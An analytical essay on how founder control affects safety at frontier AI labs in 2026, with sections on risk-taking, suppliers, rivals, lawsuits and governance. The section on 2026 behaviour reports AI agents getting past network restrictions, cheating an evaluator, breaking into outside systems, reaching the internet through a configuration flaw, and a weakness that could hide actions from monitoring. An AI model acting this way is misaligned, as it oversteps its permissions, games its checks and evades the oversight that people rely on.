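The founders' pledge to give away 80% of their stock could make them even less cautious. A charity's second billion dollars may do nearly as much good as its first, so someone who plans to give money away has reason to care more about the average result than the spread. The earlier project, which raises a company's value by 60% or cuts it by 40%, would add an average of $1.6 billion to a $16 billion donation. An owner with logarithmic utility who meant to keep the money would refuse the project, but a donor might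 accept it.

This reasoning covers only financial risk. A founder who wants to fund work on AI safety may take risks with the company's value but be careful about harm to the public. A founder whose whole fortune is in a lab may fear falling behind competitors more than an accident, and so release models sooner. The European studies measured the volatility of profits, which can't distinguish caution about money from caution about public harm.

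The argument that a leader's wealth affects risk-taking applies differently at each lab. Musk's stake in SpaceX alone was worth about $700 billion at the offer price, excluding shares he has yet to earn. Altman received no stock in OpenAI's reorganisation, so the value of a stake gave him no reason to take more risk or less. Overall, the effect of wealth is weaker at these labs than at the firms studied, and it could push a lab towards more risk or less.

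### Researchers who leave

Studies of founders' deaths measured innovation by patents. That measure suits drug companies better than frontier labs, which can keep a training method secret instead of patenting it. Anthropic plans to move more of its research into highly restricted computing clusters to protect its "algorithmic secrets", according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Patent records may show little difference between good and bad years for research at such a company.

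The finding that inventors leave after a founder does is more likely to carry over to frontier labs. In 2023, 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave over Altman's dismissal, according to an online summary of *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a 2026 paper by the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter. Fried and Reiter add that the researchers who seemed most concerned about safety later left to start ventures that could compete with OpenAI.

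Those researchers left after the founder had returned. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, when all seven of its founders were still there, and accused the labs of "gambling with our lives". Staff can therefore leave because of what a founder does as well as because a founder has left.

The 2023 letter doesn't show why people signed it. They may have believed in Altman's plans, or they may have wanted to protect the value of their stock. The *Harvard Law Review*'s *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* argues that commercial pressure leads AI companies into "amoral drift." According to Fried and Reiter, it describes employees with stock as "superstakeholders" who will care more about profit than the mission.

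These departures could also make a founder's decisions more extreme. In the earlier example, five executives whose errors had a correlation of 0.5 made a typical joint error of $15.5 million. If the executives who disagree most with the founder leave and the correlation within the new team rises to 0.8, the typical joint error rises to $18.3 million. The evidence on inventors gives some reason to expect this, but researchers have not tested whether it happens at labs.

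### Young companies worth more than a trillion dollars

Anthropic was five years old when it listed and worth more than $1 trillion at its offer price. The median founder-led company in Fahlenbrach's sample was four times as old and worth less than a thousandth as much.

The earlier evidence on age and size therefore has opposite implications for Anthropic, which is both young and large. Founders' knowledge seemed to matter most at young dual-class companies, which suggests that Anthropic's founders are hard to replace. But shares in the largest companies did not fall on average when chief executives died suddenly, which suggests that investors should worry less about losing them.

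Founder control may also become a net loss for shareholders sooner in a fast-moving industry. In the worked example based on the model of Kim and colleagues, a dual-class company loses its premium after 11 years. If the founder becomes entrenched twice as fast and nothing else changes, the initial premium is 4% instead of 8% and disappears after about three and a half years. The model doesn't show how fast a lab's founder becomes entrenched. AI researchers' knowledge may go out of date quickly, but so may outsiders' understanding of the company, which would prolong the founder's advantage.

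SpaceX is even harder to classify by age, because it is a mature rocket company that bought a young AI lab. The result on firm age gives no clear prediction for any of these companies.

### Suppliers with more power than their votes suggest

Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion on purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal. Of this, $69.8 billion was due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. The $417 billion figure in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) covers only future leases.

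These commitments resemble debt, because Anthropic must pay whether or not it trains a new model. Over the next year, the payments average about $8 billion every six weeks. The company can afford them for now. It had $132 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its listing and a private share sale raised about $105 billion more. But if all the commitments fall due in less than about 13 years, the yearly payments will have to rise.

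A delay becomes more expensive as fixed payments grow, even for founders whom no shareholder can outvote. The payments make a long pause harder to finance, but labs did slow down in 2026. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that the companies cannot slow down because the money already invested in computing was a bet on speed.

Some of Anthropic's suppliers are also shareholders. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought $26 billion of its stock in the private sale, and Amazon and Google each hold stock worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. Amazon and Google can influence Anthropic without votes by changing the price or amount of computing power they offer it.

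SpaceX also supplies computing power to other AI companies. Bell (2026), in *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*, reports that several AI companies had problems at about the same time. A founder with 82% of the votes at one lab may therefore have some influence over labs where he has no votes.

Legal scholars describe similar channels. Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Restructuring of AI Startups*, contrasts the structures of OpenAI and Anthropic with the usual start-up structure. Fried and Reiter cite an earlier draft of the paper as identifying three groups that could push safety aside: investors who provide money in stages, large technology companies with influence over the lab, and founders the company can't do without.

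Voting rights still determine who chooses the directors. But they measure power less well at a lab than at the older dual-class companies, because a supplier can, without casting a vote, limit what the controller can do.

### Rivals who respond

Comparisons between founder-led companies and others generally assume that one company's conduct doesn't change another's. If an olive mill in Jaén took fewer risks, the other mills had no reason to take more. But a frontier lab that slows down may lose customers and researchers to its rivals, and those rivals may speed up to keep them.

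Mathur reports that Dario Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial, because leading US labs are often only a few months apart and Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind. Fried and Reiter also argue that if only one or two labs have mission-driven directors, other labs will rush to take the profitable opportunities that the cautious ones give up.

Suppose five labs each have a 1% chance a year of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one does so is 4.9%. If one lab removes its own risk entirely, the total falls to 3.9%. If the other four respond by moving faster and their risk rises to 1.25% each, the total is 4.9% again.

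Influence can also make rivals more careful. If one lab's example led all five to cut their risk to 0.75%, the total would fall to 3.7%, a larger reduction than the lab could achieve by removing only its own risk. There was some sign of this in September 2026, when Amodei called for the industry to slow down and promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Altman made the same promise, Musk wrote that "Dario is right" and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right. A founder whom investors can't dismiss may find it easier to make such a promise, although Altman made it without holding any votes.

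Altman had also discussed with staff whether to coordinate a voluntary pause with other labs, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). In November, OpenAI proposed shared standards so that cautious labs would not lose out (*ChatGPT Turns 4*, The Free Press Journal, 2026). But OpenAI's essay making the proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, also credits competition with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power.

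Even a perfect estimate of how founder control changes one company's risk would not show how it changes the total risk from all the labs.

### Rules with almost no record of enforcement

The studies of pollution and accounting rely on years of inspections, restatements and penalties. Rules specific to frontier AI are new, so there are few recorded violations. Cases under older laws have begun to appear, and several concern the lab with the strongest founder control.

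Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX and affiliated companies on 23 November 2026, alleging that xAI's chatbot, Grok, had generated sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued by Two US States* reports that Virginia's complaint cites an estimate of three million sexualised images over 11 days, 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The states also allege that the team testing Grok's safeguards shrank to two or three people. SpaceX says it has zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation and has strengthened the filters that screen requests and images. No court has yet decided the cases.

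Oregon's complaint also shows why a large number of reports can be poor evidence of compliance. It alleges that xAI sent more than 135,000 reports to the US centre for missing and exploited children, but that fewer than 13,500 initially contained enough information for investigators to act on. A study that counted reports would make the company look unusually diligent.

This case gives little support to the argument that reputation restrains owners. Family firms polluted less near their plants, where neighbours knew whom to blame. Musk's name is closely associated with Grok, and many of the images appeared publicly on X, yet the states allege that the companies promoted the feature commercially.

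New Mexico went further and sued Musk himself on 1 December, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026). The state alleges that the companies ignored warnings from staff. Musk can't be dismissed without his own agreement, so personal liability could partly replace the threat of dismissal that Lel found at other companies after environmental offences, but only if such suits succeed and the penalties are large relative to his fortune.

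There are too few cases to tell yet whether the mechanisms that seem to make family firms comply more often with some rules also operate at labs.

### How the labs behaved in 2026

SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI provide one example of each main type of control. SpaceX's record doesn't necessarily represent Meta's, even though each company has a single controlling founder.

| Lab and control | What it paused or delayed | Reason the company gave | Incidents that became public |
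|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (one founder) | Grok 4.8 | A software rewrite | Sexual images that led to lawsuits by three states |
| Anthropic (founders beside a trust) | Start of training for its next model, by at least six weeks | Higher safety and security standards | Four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests |
| OpenAI (no founder majority) | Frontier training in August, and training of its most capable models for 11 days in September | Models that got past the limits of their test environments | Attacks by its agents on outside systems, including Hugging Face's |

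Both of OpenAI's slowdowns followed incidents. Between May and July, its AI agents got past network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until July, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. In August, OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*).

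The second pause began around 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own defences, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research separately found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

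Anthropic's delay differs in that, according to Amodei, no incident prompted it. The company postponed the start of pre-training, the first large stage of building a model, from November to January and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. It had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

SpaceX launched Grok 4.7 on 21 September, about a day after OpenAI's second pause began. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) indicates that the release included safety improvements, so SpaceX was not ignoring safety altogether. Musk blamed Grok 4.8's delay on the time it took to rewrite the company's training software, according to *Grok 4.8 arrive cette semaine, annonce Elon Musk* (Tesla Mag, 2026).

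OpenAI had the most reason to pause training because its agents had caused serious incidents, and pausing after an accident isn't clearly better than avoiding one. OpenAI was short of computing power and had stopped new sign-ups for its $200 ChatGPT plan, so the pause may also have freed capacity for customers. The pause therefore doesn't show that the lab with the strongest founder control was the least cautious.

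The incident counts depend on how hard each lab looked. Anthropic found its four incidents by searching about 141,000 test transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure. At that rate, about one in 35,000, a lab that searched only 1,000 would probably have found none. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, which shows that the problem was widespread and that the company was looking for it.

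### Why five labs can't show the effect of control

With only five labs, even a perfect match between control and behavior would be weak evidence. Suppose two of the five paused training for safety in a given year, and they were the two whose founders can't elect the whole board. There are ten ways to choose two labs from five, so if control made no difference, this match would still happen by chance one time in ten. That is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and no result with this grouping could give a lower probability.

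The grouping also depends on whether a researcher counts Anthropic's seven founders as controllers. If so, OpenAI is the only lab without founder control. If exactly one lab paused, it would be OpenAI by chance one time in five.

More years of data would help only slowly. Suppose controlled labs had a 20% chance of a serious incident each year and other labs had a 10% chance. A study would need about 200 annual observations of each kind of lab to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the 5% level. With two labs in the smaller group, collecting them would take a century, and the industry would be very different by then.

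This calculation also assumes that the labs act independently. In September 2026, their leaders responded to one another within days, so the five labs provide fewer than five independent observations. The labs also differ in size, age, products, suppliers and the number of incidents they have faced, and five observations are too few to adjust for all these differences.

Comparing one lab before and after a change of control would avoid some of the differences between labs. Anthropic is one such case, because its leaders had no extra votes until 2026, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. But its listing raised a huge amount of money in the same year, and its rivals were pausing too, so nobody can separate the effect of the founders' votes from these other changes. Its founders had also created the trust in 2023, so they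 may have been unusually cautious before they had the votes.

### Founder control as a shield for safety

The best argument for founder control is that a founder with enough votes can delay a release without being replaced. In the early-release example, waiting would cost shareholders an average of $39.5 billion, so they have a reason to replace a chief executive who waits. Two people familiar with Anthropic's plans told The Information that the founders' extra votes would help insulate them from outside shareholders. On the day of the listing, Amodei said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," and promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that new systems were safe.

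The corporate evidence gives this argument some support. Kang and colleagues found that CEOs who had more to fear from dismissal ran plants that polluted more. Anthropic's delay, which no incident forced, also fits. But both the trust and the founders protect Amodei from investors, and OpenAI paused without a founder majority, so the founders' votes may not have been necessary.

The same protection helps a founder who wants to go faster. Public shareholders would gain from the early release in the example, so they would have little reason to restrain this founder even if they could. The case for founder control therefore depends on the founder caring more about outsiders than shareholders do. Dyck and colleagues found that controlling families who cared about the environment mostly reduced emissions where it was cheap, and a long pause would be expensive for a lab.

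A controller can also reverse a commitment that no one else has the power to enforce. xAI began as a Nevada benefit corporation, a legal form that requires companies to report on their public benefits. The Future of Life Institute (2026) reports that xAI later dropped this status but, before the change became public, continued to claim it in its lawsuit against OpenAI until at least May 2025. UA.News reports that Anthropic told investors that the interests of its trust and founders may differ from those of other shareholders. This disclosure helps investors price the stock but doesn't protect the public.

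Gadinis (2026) argues in a law-school presentation that corporations, not governments, make the most consequential decisions about AI, such as how to train it and test its safety. If so, it matters to the public whether anyone inside a company can overrule its founder. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, saw the promise and the limits of non-profit control in OpenAI's brief dismissal of Altman, while later work has focused on the limits.

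### Can trustees or a non-profit overrule a founder?

Critics usually argue that independent guardians of a company's mission will do too little, because the company needs investors, founders and staff more than it needs the guardians. The *Harvard Law Review* piece makes this argument and expresses doubt that OpenAI's and Anthropic's structures are well suited to ensuring safety.

Fried and Reiter worry that guardians may also do too much. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company that Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever let a self-appointing group of independent directors protect the brand's social mission. In 2021, the directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of its Israeli seller. Unilever lost billions of dollars of market value in the dispute, and in 2022 it gave the seller the right to carry on indefinitely, which was the opposite of what the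 directors wanted.

They see OpenAI's failed dismissal of Altman as the second example, because the directors endangered the company and set back their own mission. But they acknowledge that only two companies have had guardians whom investors can't remove. OpenAI is also a doubtful example. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety, led to the dismissal. If so, the dismissal shows how hard it is to remove a founder, but it is weaker evidence of what happens when guardians enforce a safety mission.

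OpenAI's formal checks are stronger now. Under its agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The business's directors must ignore investors' interests on safety and security matters, according to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026). But Altman or someone he designates still decides first whether a model is safe enough to release.

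Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the business's board. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard for them not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board, which should help. But Fried told Fortune (2026) that if the structure made a listing difficult, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

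It is less clear who could stop a release at Anthropic. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL. But Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that the board make such decisions. The founders helped choose the first trustees, and Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

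Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that labs could make such promises easier to check by naming the person responsible for each decision, saying when the arrangement began, publishing figures such as how many decisions changed after a challenge, and showing that someone has used or tested the power to stop. OpenAI's September pause shows that its management can stop training, but not whether the safety committee could stop a release that Altman wanted.

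Anthropic's investors may have a check on its trustees. When Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026, a large enough majority of stockholders could end the trust's power, although Anthropic had not published the full details. Fried and Reiter call this a "kill switch" and think it makes a disaster like Ben & Jerry's less likely but weakens the trustees. If the founders' new 50.1% of the votes counts towards that majority, investors can no longer end the trust's power without the founders' support. The founders, whom the trustees are meant to restrain, would need only some of the other shareholders to do so.
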